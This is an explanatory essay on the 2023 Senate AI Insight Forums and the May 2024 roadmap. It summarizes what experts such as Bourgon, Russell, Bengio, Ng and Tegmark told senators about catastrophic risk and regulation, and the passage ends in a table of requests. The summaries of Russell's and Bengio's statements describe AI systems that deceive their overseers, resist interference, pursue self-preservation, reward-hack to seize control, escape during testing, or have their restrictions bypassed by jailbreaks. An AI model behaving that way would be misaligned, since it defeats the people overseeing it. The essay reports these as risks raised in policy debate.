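# The May 2024 Senate AI policy roadmap and catastrophic risk

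## How the Senate came to write an AI roadmap

On 15 May 2024 four United States senators, calling themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a 31-page roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. The group had two Democrats, then Majority Leader Chuck Schumer of New York and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The roadmap grew out of the AI Insight Forums, nine closed discussions that the senators held with more than 150 experts at the Senate in the autumn of 2023. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024), published the same day as the roadmap, groups its recommendations into federal spending, new legislation and subjects for further study.

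Readers of the roadmap have argued over its treatment of catastrophic risk, the chance that AI contributes to harm on a very large scale. The roadmap gives the example of a hostile state using AI to improve a biological weapon. The four senators listed "potential doomsday scenarios" among the worries that had brought them together, and they gave one of the nine forums to the subject. Yet the report spends only a few pages on such dangers and leaves every decision about them to Senate committees, so readers disagree about what people who feared a catastrophe gained by taking part.

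### The alarms of spring 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. By the following June, the new chatbots had heightened an old worry that AI systems might outsmart people and run out of control, Jalonick (2023) reported for the Associated Press in *Top Democrat Chuck Schumer calls A.I. a ‘moment of revolution’*. Two short public texts had by then expressed that worry in political terms.

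The first was an open letter of March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, counted nearly 34,000 signatures by December. The signatories included Elon Musk and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, both later guests at the forum on doomsday scenarios.

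The letter concerned frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The models that qualify change as the technology advances. In 2019 the most advanced model was GPT-2, which could not reliably count to ten, as Bengio (2023) told the senators in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*. Four years later GPT-4 was at the frontier.

At the end of May several hundred scientists and executives, some of them from Microsoft and Google, signed a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Existential risk, the extreme end of catastrophic risk, includes both extinction and a permanent loss of human control. Bourgon (2023), who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, told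 senators in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* to expect people to "lose control of the future" to very capable AI systems. Unlike the bioweapon case, in which someone uses AI to do deliberate harm, this could happen without anyone intending harm.

The order of events suggests some caution about how much these texts influenced the Senate. According to Akin's *Senate Majority Leader Schumer Continues Push for AI Framework* (2023), an alert from a Washington law firm, Schumer first announced his push for AI legislation in April, so the extinction statement cannot have started it. The statement did not dominate what followed, either. A week after it appeared, Schumer, Young and colleagues (2023) wrote to every senator to announce three briefings on AI. They mentioned "risks" only in general terms, and the one harm they named was job displacement. Their questions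 for the briefings concerned the current state of AI, American leadership at the frontier, and military and intelligence uses.

Schumer went further on 21 June, in a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The published text, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, sets out a framework with innovation as its "north star" and four conditions. "Security" covered foreign adversaries and workers' livelihoods. "Accountability" was for companies whose products exploit children, workers or people with addictions. "Foundations" meant democracy, above all elections. "Explainability" meant that users should be able to find out why a system gave the answer it did. His list of AI's dangers began with lost jobs and misinformation and ended with "the risk of being unable to manage this technology altogether".

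He also gave an argument for legislation that applies to every item on that list. Companies might not build in safeguards on their own, he said, and certainly not if their competitors were free to skip them. The White House later announced, in July and September 2023, that fifteen AI companies had made voluntary commitments, including one to test their systems thoroughly before release. A company that skipped the tests would break a promise but no law. Under binding oversight, an agency could fine the company or hold back the product for skipping them. Schumer repeated his point after the first forum, in *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks Outside Of The Inaugural Senate AI Insight*, saying that rogue companies would ignore voluntary guidelines and drag the others down with them.

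### How a bill becomes law, and where a working group fits

Congress has to pass a law to create a duty of that kind. In the Senate, a bill normally goes first to its committee of jurisdiction, which has authority over the bill's subject. Armed Services handles military uses of AI, for example, and Commerce handles much of the technology industry. The committee's chair decides whether to take up the bill. If the chair does, the committee may hold hearings and then a markup, a meeting in which members propose changes and vote on whether to send the bill to the full Senate. Most bills get no markup and go no further.

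A bill that gets through then needs floor time. The majority leader largely decides what the full Senate debates, and nominations and spending bills compete for the same hours. Opponents can prolong a debate unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. In 2023 and 2024 the Democrats and their independent allies held 51 seats, so an AI bill that met resistance needed at least nine Republican votes. The Republican-controlled House also had to pass the same text, and the president had to sign it.

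Congress funds a programme in two steps. An authorization law creates the programme and permits spending on it, and an appropriation law provides the money. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group urged Congress to do both for the National AI Research Resource, a scheme to give researchers shared access to computing power and data. Congress would authorize it by passing the CREATE AI Act and fund it separately. Without the funding, the programme would exist in law but have no money.

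A leader's working group has no part in this sequence, because the Senate does not refer bills to it and it holds no markups to amend or approve them. Fortune (2023) mistakenly wrote that December that "a U.S. Senate committee" had hosted the forums. The four senators had no powers beyond those each already held. They could introduce bills, and in October 2023 they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act, which would set up a bug bounty programme (rewards for people who find flaws) and order several studies. Like any other bill, it needed a committee to consider it.

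Schumer's position did give the group weight. He could promise floor time to a committee that produced something, and the Senate's rules allow a bill to reach the calendar without passing through committee. But he would still have needed 60 votes, and a chair he had just bypassed would be unlikely to provide one. Jalonick called Schumer's personal involvement unusual, because Senate leaders tend to leave the drafting to individual senators or committees. Schumer said in June that the committees must remain "the key drivers" of the response to AI. That left him and his three colleagues to put experts in front of senators and then try to persuade the chairs to act.

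### Three briefings and nine forums

The process began with briefings for senators. On 13 June 2023 the Senate held what Schumer, in the floor speech *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), called its first all-senators briefing devoted solely to AI. The next, on 11 July, was classified. According to Akin's *Senate Convenes Second and Third AI Briefings* (2023), the speakers included the Director of National Intelligence, Avril Haines, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense, Kathleen Hicks, and the topics were national security and the military's capabilities. Schumer said afterwards that comprehensive legislation would take "not years, and not days and weeks, but months".

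The third briefing, on 26 July, concerned the future of the technology. The speakers whom Schumer named in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Announcing The Third All-Senate Briefing* came from Argonne National Laboratory, the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, came away talking about AI's "tremendous positive benefits" and the need to invest, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Senators hear from government officials at Schumer’s third briefing on AI* (2023). (The roadmap's account of the summer has the briefings "culminating" in the classified one. That was the plan in June, but the order changed.)

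The forums followed in the autumn. In his June speech Schumer had listed ten topics, among them "guarding against doomsday scenarios". The senators ended up with nine sessions on six days, under these titles in the roadmap:

| Forum | Date in 2023 | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 September | Inaugural forum |
| 2 | 24 October | Supporting U.S. innovation in AI |
| 3 | 1 November | AI and the workforce |
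| 4 | 1 November | High-impact uses of AI |
| 5 | 8 November | Elections and democracy |
| 6 | 8 November | Privacy and liability |
| 7 | 29 November | Transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright |
| 8 | 6 December | Safeguarding against AI risks |
| 9 | 6 December | National security |

The eighth forum matters most for catastrophic risk. Its title changed, but on the day it was held, its participants knew it as "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend.

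All nine forums worked in roughly the same way. The four senators moderated and invited every other senator, along with relevant staff. Guests sat around a table and talked to one another as well as to the hosts. For the eighth forum, they also sent in written statements of up to five pages each beforehand. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) said that morning would include an hour on long-term risks, led mostly by him and Young, and an hour on possible solutions, with Rounds and Heinrich taking over towards the end. Two hours was short for seventeen guests, and the first forum had been allotted about six.

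Attendance by senators fell after the first session in September, though the figures are incomplete. Schumer counted more than 60 senators at that session and Miller more than 65. Besides the hosts, Miller listed only two senators at the eighth forum, Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin and Alex Padilla of California, but noted that more guests and congressional staff than usual were in the room. By Schumer's count, more than 70 senators attended at least one forum. Those who attended only one most likely came in September, to hear Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, and so missed the session on catastrophic risk.

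### The argument over closed doors

Before the first forum, VentureBeat reported that it would be closed to the press and the public, who would get a readout afterwards. Fortune (2023) reported on the eve of the event that the format and the guest list, which included many technology executives, were already causing a backlash.

In June, Schumer had explained why he wanted a new kind of meeting. In an ordinary hearing, witnesses read out statements and each senator then has five minutes for questions, often on unrelated matters. He thought this would fail for AI, a field with so little legislative history that "Experts aren't even sure which questions policymakers should be asking". He also thought the technology would move on before Congress finished its usual steps. He wanted developers, scientists, union leaders and sceptics to argue in one room and do "years of work in a matter of months".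 In the roadmap, the four senators wrote that they had wanted an "unvarnished" discussion. They added that AI does not fall neatly under any one committee, and that the people who build it and the people who worry about it are "too often siloed from one another".

Most of these reasons justify a long conversation among people who disagree, but the senators could have held that in public. Only the wish for candour explains why they met in private. There is some evidence that privacy made people more candid. Participants in the fourth forum told Miller that people spoke more freely than they would have at a hearing. They said this was partly why Hoan Ton-That, head of the facial-recognition company Clearview AI, took up a notable share of the time. The forum had sixteen guests, two hours and a loose format, which favoured people who kept talking. Dominique Harrison, a racial-equity consultant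 who wanted to say more about discrimination in lending, never got a second turn.

The best-known critic was Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts who attended the first forum. She called closed-door sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" for making law and asked why even reporters had to stay outside. She also objected that the senators could only listen, telling reporters that they "ask no questions" (Axios, 2023). Senators did question the guests in later sessions. Schumer opened the eighth forum with a question to all seventeen participants, and he directed the first questions of the ninth to Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Schumer had told reporters in September that future forums could be open to the public, but all nine were closed.

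Some journalists asked how anyone could hold the participants to account for what they said in private, and others dismissed the first forum as scripted theatre. Several senators doubted that it would lead anywhere. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had expected "a nothingburger" but said she had learned a lot. The senators' doubts and Lummis's account of learning a lot are both compatible with what Axios (2023) had pointed out the day before, that any substantive work would happen in the committees. If the forums were meant only to teach senators about AI, the case for privacy is fairly good. The case weakens to the extent that the senators meant to find consensus there and pass it on to the people who write the bills, which is the aim the roadmap describes.

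The forums were only partly secret. Schumer's office published senators' opening remarks and most of the guests' written statements, for instance in the U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. The committees also kept meeting in public. The day before the first forum, a Judiciary subcommittee led by Blumenthal and the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley held a hearing on AI legislation, and the transcript is public.

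There is no such transcript for the forums. The roadmap's appendix summarizes each in one paragraph, using phrases like "some participants" and "several participants" instead of names. It links to written statements from every forum except the first, which most senators attended. Outsiders can therefore read what Bengio or Bourgon submitted, but to learn what they said in the room and how the senators received it, they have to rely on the recollections of people who were there, many of whom had a stake in the outcome.

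### From the last forum to the roadmap

When the last two forums ended on 6 December 2023, Rounds told the press that it was now the committees' turn to choose the subjects they wanted to take up, Miller reported. The roadmap came out a little over five months later. By then Schumer had scaled back his plans. In June 2023 he had promised to work very hard on "comprehensive legislation". At a technology exposition in early May 2024, he said that the Senate would not wait for "one huge comprehensive plan" and that individual committees would turn parts of the roadmap into bills as each part was ready, Miller and colleagues reported.

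He repeated this on the Senate floor on 15 May. "It's the committees that do the legislating", he said in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*. He also said he hoped for new laws by the end of the year and planned to meet Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, to involve the House. The same day, the Rules Committee marked up three AI bills, all about elections.

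## Who was invited, and what senators were told about catastrophic risk

Schumer told the guests at the sixth forum that it had been "a top priority to bring together a balanced group", according to Vote Smart's *Statements From The Sixth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group printed the attendance lists in the roadmap's appendix, so readers can check the balance themselves. The nine lists have 174 entries but only 169 people, because five people appear twice: Alex Karp of the data company Palantir, Eric Fanning of the Aerospace Industries Association, Eric Schmidt and Ylli Bajraktari of the Special Competitive Studies Project (a think tank on technology and national security), and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions. Some of the 169 probably came as aides. Nine organisations, including Meta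 and Tesla, had at least two people on the list for the first forum, and the senators did not mark who was accompanying whom.

Sorted by the employer that the senators gave for each person, the entries divide like this:

| Affiliation | All nine forums | Eighth forum |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, investors and trade associations | 77 | 7 |
| Civil rights and accountability groups | 24 | 2 |
| Universities and research institutes | 23 | 4 |
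| Think tanks | 23 | 2 |
| Trade unions | 16 | 1 |
| Current and former officials, professional bodies, others | 8 | 0 |
| Safety advocacy groups | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 174 | 17 |

Some entries could go in another row. Cathy O'Neil, a well-known critic of biased algorithms, counts as business because she runs an auditing firm, and Margaret Mitchell does because she is chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face. But moving a dozen such people would still leave business with by far the most places. It had 44 per cent overall and 19 of the 31 at the first forum, the one that most senators attended. The balance varied by topic. Unions outnumbered companies five to four at the workforce forum, and civil rights and accountability groups outnumbered business six to four at the one on privacy and liability.

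Few of those invited were safety advocates, meaning people mainly concerned with catastrophic or existential risk, and they were spread across the forums. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which had published the letter calling for a pause, attended the second forum. Mackenzie Arnold of the Legal Priorities Project, which studies how law can reduce large-scale risks, attended the sixth, and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute attended the eighth. At least two professors at the eighth forum, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, shared their concern. No safety group was represented at the first forum, but Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had signed the statement on extinction, both attended.

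None of the nine lists includes the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement, or the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied in Washington for safety legislation. The appendix names only the people who came, so it doesn't show whether the senators left these groups out or the groups declined an invitation.

### Two hours on doomsday scenarios

When Schumer opened the eighth forum on 6 December 2023, he asked his seventeen guests to be "concrete and sober" and said that the aim was to consider "what guardrails, if any", Congress should set against long-term harm. He asked whether AI could make it easier for someone to create a deadly new pathogen, how many breakthroughs stood between ChatGPT and a system smarter than any human, and whether other countries would hold back if the United States did. He also wanted to hear about the merits and dangers of open-source models, whose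 developers publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so that anyone can run the model and alter it.

Then he asked his guests to stop comparing AI with fire, electricity, nuclear power or bioweapons. He thought AI was more dangerous than electricity but, in most of its uses, less dangerous than a nuclear reactor. The written statements had already made such comparisons. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, had compared AI to electricity in his first paragraph, and Bengio had pointed out that governments know where uranium is.

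The senators published a statement from every guest except Ballantyne. Ten of the seventeen matter most for catastrophic risk because they argued about how likely a catastrophe was or what to do about it. The others included a specialist on Chinese science policy and the heads of Boston Dynamics, which makes robots, and Pindrop, which detects voice fraud.

Bourgon later wrote that one of his main points in the room was that "upcoming general AI systems are different", and that the policy methods of the past fifty years would not work on them. In the roadmap's appendix, the senators wrote that participants "varied substantially" in their concern about catastrophic and existential risk. They recorded agreement on the need for collaboration and for more research, including standard baselines for assessing risk. They also noted that several people wanted Congress to stay focused on existing harms.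 The senators' paragraph does not mention licensing, mandatory tests or a power to halt development, although guests had asked for all of these in writing.

### The case for controls on developers

Bourgon made the bleakest argument. Once researchers automate a mental task such as chess, he wrote, machines usually overtake the best humans and stay ahead. He expected the same in scientific research, persuasion and planning how to gain power, and argued that nobody would be able to steer a system with such abilities. Developers create a modern AI model by running a learning procedure over a vast amount of data, which produces trillions of numbers that nobody can interpret. After more than a decade of research on alignment, his institute judged that people were nowhere near a solution and might need generations to find one. Yet a growing number of researchers thought that AI could match people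 at most mental tasks within ten years. If developers built smarter-than-human AI before anyone solved alignment, he wrote, the most likely outcome was human extinction. The machines would not have to be hostile, just as people have wiped out many species without hating them, because human goals conflicted with what those species needed.

Bourgon granted that existing systems posed no existential threat. His forecast depends heavily on his institute's estimate of how hard alignment is, which he had little room to support in five pages. Someone who expects researchers to solve alignment as they go could accept everything he wrote about chess and still reject his forecast.

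Ideally, he wrote, the government would set up a new office to monitor AI risks, with power to license the development of frontier models. In the meantime, Congress could require companies to test their models for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the new AI Safety Institute in the Department of Commerce. If the results revealed a national security emergency, the institute could order a company to stop. He also wanted a registry of advanced AI chips and their locations and owners, more money to enforce existing limits on chip exports, and research into how to verify whether someone is using a computing cluster to develop AI. Chips matter to his plan because it is hard to train a state-of-the-art model without large numbers of them. His long-term goal was an international coalition whose members would agree not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed that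 it was safe, with no exceptions for governments or armies.

Russell, a Berkeley professor who had worked on AI for more than forty years, gave a different account of how control might fail. Engineers have traditionally built machines to pursue an objective that a person specifies. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, named the danger of this approach after King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. He gave the early example of social media companies, which told their algorithms to maximise clicks. The algorithms did so partly by manipulating users and polarising societies. A more capable system with a badly chosen objective could acquire resources, resist interference and deceive the people in charge to achieve it. He considered chatbots worse in one respect. Training them to imitate human writing may give them human goals, and nobody can determine what those goals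 are.

He was more guarded than Bourgon about timing. He wrote that chatbots were "probably a piece of the AGI puzzle", but that nobody knew what the other pieces were. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. He thought it better to prepare too early than too late.

Russell argued that a developer should have to demonstrate to regulators that a system is safe before releasing it, as governments already require for aircraft, medicines and nuclear power. Since "safe" is too vague to test, he proposed starting with "red lines", behaviours that a developer must prove its system will never show. His examples were copying itself, breaking into other computers, revealing classified information and defaming real people. If a system crossed a line, regulators would take it off the market and might fine the company. Every copy of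 an open-source model would have to register itself and contain code that let a regulator shut it down.

Applied strictly, these rules would have removed some popular products from sale, because Russell listed the defamation of real people among the known faults of existing chatbots. He also said that nobody understood how the models worked inside, so no company could have supplied the proof. He seems to have accepted this, since he wrote that an important side effect would be to make developers do the research needed to build predictable systems.

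Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, the method behind modern AI, described several ways people could lose control of AI. Someone might deliberately instruct a powerful system to preserve itself above all else. Developers might fail to give a system the goals they intended, since no one knew how to do that reliably. He cited researchers who had found a string of characters that bypassed ChatGPT's restrictions. A system that had learned from rewards might come to pursue the reward itself and seize control from its operators to secure it, which researchers call reward hacking. People might also hand over control gradually, as organisations left more decisions to AI to keep up with competitors doing the same.

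Bengio admitted that nobody can be fully confident about dangers that researchers have not reproduced in a laboratory, but he thought the academic work he knew of made catastrophe "a distinct possibility, not a remote one". He also disputed the common objection that a developer could simply unplug a dangerous system, since an unscrupulous developer might have ordered the dangerous behaviour and an honest one might be earning too much from the system to turn it off. He therefore wanted a regulator to hold a one-way off-switch.

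Like Russell, Bengio put the burden of proof on the developer, but he wanted proof before a company finished training a model as well as before it released one. The earlier check matters if a model can do damage inside the company, for example by escaping during a test. Russell's rule, as he worded it, would apply to such a model only at release. Because no one can test a model that does not yet exist, Bengio proposed using the amount of computing power that goes into training, usually called compute, as a rough indicator of danger. President Biden's executive order on AI, five weeks earlier, had already told companies to report the largest training runs to the government. Bengio called that a first step and pointed out that it imposed no controls.

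He also asked for two things that the other speakers did not. He wanted a regulator, rather than a company's chief executive, to decide whether the company could publish the weights of a powerful frontier model. He noted that researchers had removed the safety protections from Meta's Llama 2, an open model, for a few hundred dollars. He also wanted several democracies to fund non-profit frontier laboratories that would share what they learned, so that if one AI went rogue the others could help defend against it. He worried about a single dominant laboratory almost as much as an uncontrolled AI, because whoever ran the laboratory could use it to overthrow democratic institutions.

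### Tegmark and Arnold at the other forums

Six weeks before the eighth forum, Tegmark had made a similar case to a less receptive audience at the second forum, which was about innovation and included the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and John Doerr. In *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), he argued that the country could have the innovation without the most dangerous systems. He divided AI into narrow systems built for one task, general-purpose systems that people can control, and "uncontrollable" systems far beyond human ability in almost every field. He thought the first two could deliver nearly all the benefits people hoped for, but that the leading companies were trying to build the third.

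Tegmark also gave senators a commercial reason to regulate. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, after engineers at the supplier had noticed the design fault and failed to tell customers. The United States authorised no new nuclear plant for more than thirty years afterwards. Tegmark believed that stronger oversight would probably have prevented the accident and saved the industry, and he warned that the same could happen to AI.

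He made five requests. He wanted independent auditors to examine highly capable general-purpose systems, and narrow ones in high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure, before a regulator licensed them for deployment. He wanted developers to meet compulsory cybersecurity standards, and anyone who bought or leased large amounts of computing hardware, or began a large training run, to register it. He asked for a central federal authority to regulate general-purpose AI. He asked that developers be liable for the harm their systems cause, without the protection they might have under Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what users post. Finally, he asked the government to spend more on technical safety research. In their summary of this forum, the senators wrote that every attendee supported raising federal research spending to reach $32 billion a year, but they did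 not mention licences or audits.

Arnold spoke on 8 November about liability, the rules that decide who pays when a product causes harm. Liability appeals to people worried about AI because it gives companies a financial reason to prevent damage without requiring a new agency. Arnold (2023), in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, expected existing law to work well in some cases, but thought that in others courts might punish the wrong party or leave victims with nothing. Arnold saw a role for Congress because judges can rule only on the cases in front of them and would be badly placed to fix the law as a whole.

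Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, disagreed at the same forum. He argued in his *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* that lawmakers should not make an online service liable for using AI if a nearly identical service without AI would face no liability. He had ordinary consumer services in mind, so his argument does not fully address Tegmark's concern about the most powerful models. Liability is also limited by what a company can pay. No company could pay for the damage from an engineered pandemic, so the threat of a lawsuit works best for accidents that a company could survive. Bourgon suggested that Congress could make liability useful before harm occurs by specifying in law that a developer's duty of care includes rigorous and accurate testing.

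### What the companies and a biosecurity firm told senators

Two of the companies building frontier models sent senior people to the eighth forum. One was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, which describes itself as an AI safety and research company. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Kaplan (2023) explained that developers could make models more capable in a predictable way by making them larger and training them on more data. The computation behind the largest models had been growing about tenfold every year. He was concerned that developers may find it hard to keep a system reliable once it is nearly as intelligent as they are, and that very fast progress could upset employment and the balance of power between nations. He acknowledged that almost everyone who has claimed to be working on one of the biggest developments in history has been wrong.

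Most of Kaplan's statement describes what Anthropic was doing. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, published that September, the company sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic requires itself to meet stricter standards for security and for demonstrating safety at higher levels, and to pause training if its models' capabilities grow faster than its ability to meet those standards. Kaplan hoped other companies would compete to adopt similar policies, which he called a "prototype" for later regulation, but he did not ask Congress to pass anything.

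Neither did Aleksander Mądry of OpenAI. *Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (Mądry, 2023) described a new Preparedness team, which he led, and a Preparedness Framework that the company was still writing. The team would measure four kinds of catastrophic risk: persuasion tailored to individuals, cyberattacks, CBRN threats (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and models acting on their own. It would also look for dangers that nobody had thought of. Mądry wanted to replace hypothetical scenarios with measurements and forecasts. OpenAI would set thresholds that triggered changes in how it developed and released models, and an advisory body drawn from across the company would inform its decisions.

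In both plans, the company wrote the rules and judged whether it had kept them. Bourgon named Anthropic's policy in his statement and argued that it could not be enough. He wrote that the soaring value of AI companies gave them an almost overwhelming reason to keep building more capable models even when the risks were severe, and that voluntary commitments were too new to prevent a catastrophe in the short term. Schumer had made much the same argument in June about companies that skip safeguards. Kaplan and Mądry did not oppose legislation, and Kaplan plainly expected some, but neither specified in his statement which rules his company would accept.

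*Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande* (Casagrande, 2023) presented experimental evidence on whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. Casagrande's firm, Gryphon Scientific, had spent most of 2023 testing this, initially at Anthropic's request. His staff wrote several dozen questions covering every stage, from choosing an organism to releasing it, and asked the models each question at least ten times because their answers can vary. The models often made mistakes or invented answers, but they answered almost every question correctly at least some of the time, and some critical ones nearly always. One colleague, who had done postdoctoral research in a laboratory that studied a virus capable of causing a pandemic, judged the models' help with common laboratory problems to be at the level of a postdoctoral researcher.

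Gryphon also simulated models from several months or a year earlier, asking more than a dozen questions 10,000 times. The older versions did significantly worse. Casagrande inferred that a study a year earlier would have found little risk, and that models that could give real help might be available by the next year.

Knowing facts is different from carrying out an attack, and people can also find facts in a library. To test how much a model helps, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked with Gryphon on an experiment in which teams of researchers planned a biological attack on paper. Some teams had a frontier model and others had only the internet. The teams with the model did significantly better on the operational parts of their plans, but the scientific parts did not differ significantly. Casagrande warned that the experiment had too few teams to support firm conclusions. He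 wrote that no one had yet run a study large enough to show how much AI helps a would-be attacker, or in what way, and he wanted one done. His evidence supports the modest claim that models already held dangerous knowledge and were improving quickly.

### The case against

Ng had taught and built AI systems for years and now ran an investment firm, AI Fund. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Ng, 2023) argued that the government should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Ng compared a large model to a powerful electric motor. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could drive a dangerous medical device or an armed drone, so governments regulate devices and weapons instead of motors. By this reasoning, a compute threshold measures the wrong thing. He preferred rules based on the application and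 the number of people it reaches, with the strictest rules for the largest platforms.

The motor comparison works if danger enters only when someone puts a model to use. Bengio and Russell were worried that a model could pursue goals of its own, which no motor does, and in that case the application may not be the right place to look. Ng dealt with that possibility separately. He could see no plausible path to human extinction, he wrote, and he tried to show how small the risk was by multiplying the chances of the steps that would have to occur within a century:

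- A leading AI system goes rogue and adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 1 in 1,000.
- Other leading AI systems fail to notice it and help to stop it: less than 1 in 100.
- The rogue system acquires the means to kill everyone, for example access to nuclear weapons: less than 1 in 100.

The product is 1 in 10 million per century. At that rate, AI would cause human extinction about once in a billion years on average.

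Ng called the calculation an illustration and admitted that some of his assumptions were debatable. It is useful because it shows where people disagree. Bourgon would put the chance of the first step far higher, since he thought that loss of control was the likely result of building smarter-than-human AI with existing knowledge. Small changes in the guesses also change the result greatly. Someone who thinks each step is ten times as likely as Ng did gets 1 in 10,000, a thousand times his figure. The steps may not be independent, either. If one company's methods produce a rogue system, other companies' systems built with similar methods may have the same flaw and so be unlikely to raise the alarm. The calculation also covers only one scenario, leaving out the gradual surrender of decisions that Bengio described and disasters that kill millions of people without ending the species.

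Ng was sceptical about bioweapons too. He pointed out that a chatbot can tell you how to win an Olympic medal, but winning one remains very hard. He saw the laboratory work as the obstacle, and most of the biologists he had consulted agreed. He also expected a warning, because drug companies with large budgets would start to produce many new cures quickly and cheaply before a small terrorist group could design a weapon. Casagrande's results do not refute this, since his firm had tested what models know and how well people plan with them on paper, and neither exercise involved growing anything. The two men disagreed less than it seems, because both thought that someone should work through the steps of making a weapon and measure where AI makes a difference.

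Ng also suspected the motives of people who raised alarms. He thought large companies could use fear to obtain licensing rules that kept out new competitors and open-source software, while non-profits could raise money to fight dangers they had invented. Ng and Martin Casado, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had financial interests of their own, since both invested in the kind of companies that such rules would burden.

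Casado wrote the sharpest attack on the forum's premise. *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era* (Casado, 2023) lists "AI Doomerism" as the first threat. He complained that people predicted the end of humanity with little or no data, and feared they would frighten lawmakers into regulations that held back innovation. His complaint about data applied to some extent to the loss-of-control scenarios, for which Bengio conceded that laboratory evidence had limits. It applied less to the claim about biological knowledge, which Gryphon had tested.

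Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, was also sceptical but did not dismiss the subject. Omaar (2023), in *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios*, objected to the phrase "God-like AI", which the investor Ian Hogarth had made popular in a Financial Times article. She thought that religious language stirred up fear and made careful discussion harder. She recalled that some people had feared the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. It did not, and she thought that stopping the research would have been a mistake.

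One failed prediction is weak evidence about the next, and the comparison depends on whether AI developers understand their machines as well as physicists understood theirs. Bengio thought AI developers understood their machines far less well than almost any other engineers understood theirs. Omaar did not rely on the comparison alone. She wrote that experts disagreed and lawmakers could not know which of them were right, so lawmakers had to take the possibility seriously.

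She proposed an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which began with government money. It would define AGI, design tests for it, watch for its arrival and plan whom to alert. Companies would take part voluntarily, and whistleblowers could report to it. She preferred this to a scientific panel like the one on climate change because she doubted that such a young field could support a solid consensus. The institute could warn of AGI's arrival but would have no power to act. Bourgon wanted to prevent anyone from building such a system before scientists judged it safe, and by that standard the warning would come too late.

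### The case for starting with present harms

Janet Haven, the executive director of Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, rejected the priorities implied by the forum's title. She told senators that the best way to address theoretical future risks was to address the harms AI was already causing Americans, according to Data & Society (2023). She asked Congress for enforceable rules that would hold companies accountable, require transparency, protect civil rights and personal data, and give people the option not to use AI at all.

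On that last point she was closer to Russell than to Ng. Both she and Russell wanted binding oversight, and Russell had written that the harms of existing systems should not be neglected. The senators recorded several participants' argument for Haven's order of work, which was that attention to short-term problems would build the institutions needed for long-term ones. For example, an agency that learned to audit hiring software would already have inspectors and legal powers when more dangerous systems arrived. This helps most if the short-term and long-term dangers are similar. Enforcing a rule against biased lending would not by itself show whether a model can help make a virus, and on Bourgon's timetable Congress might not have had years to learn.

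### The requests

No one at the eighth forum asked for a general halt to AI development, although Bengio and Russell had signed the letter calling for a pause. Most of the demands for binding rules on catastrophic risk came from Bourgon, Russell, Bengio and Tegmark, whose demands overlapped a good deal. Research funding had the broadest support, since Ng wanted it too. He asked Congress to fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Energy and other agencies to list realistic disaster scenarios and estimate the odds of each. He opposed licensing and compute thresholds outright.

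| Request | Who made it | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing or prior approval | Bourgon, Bengio, Russell, Tegmark | Permission from a regulator before a company develops (Bourgon), fully trains (Bengio) or releases (Russell, Tegmark) a powerful system |
| Compute thresholds and registration | Bengio, Tegmark | Registration of models or training runs that use very large amounts of compute |
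| Mandatory evaluation | Bourgon, Bengio, Russell, Tegmark | Tests for dangerous capabilities, independent audits, or proof of safety from the developer |
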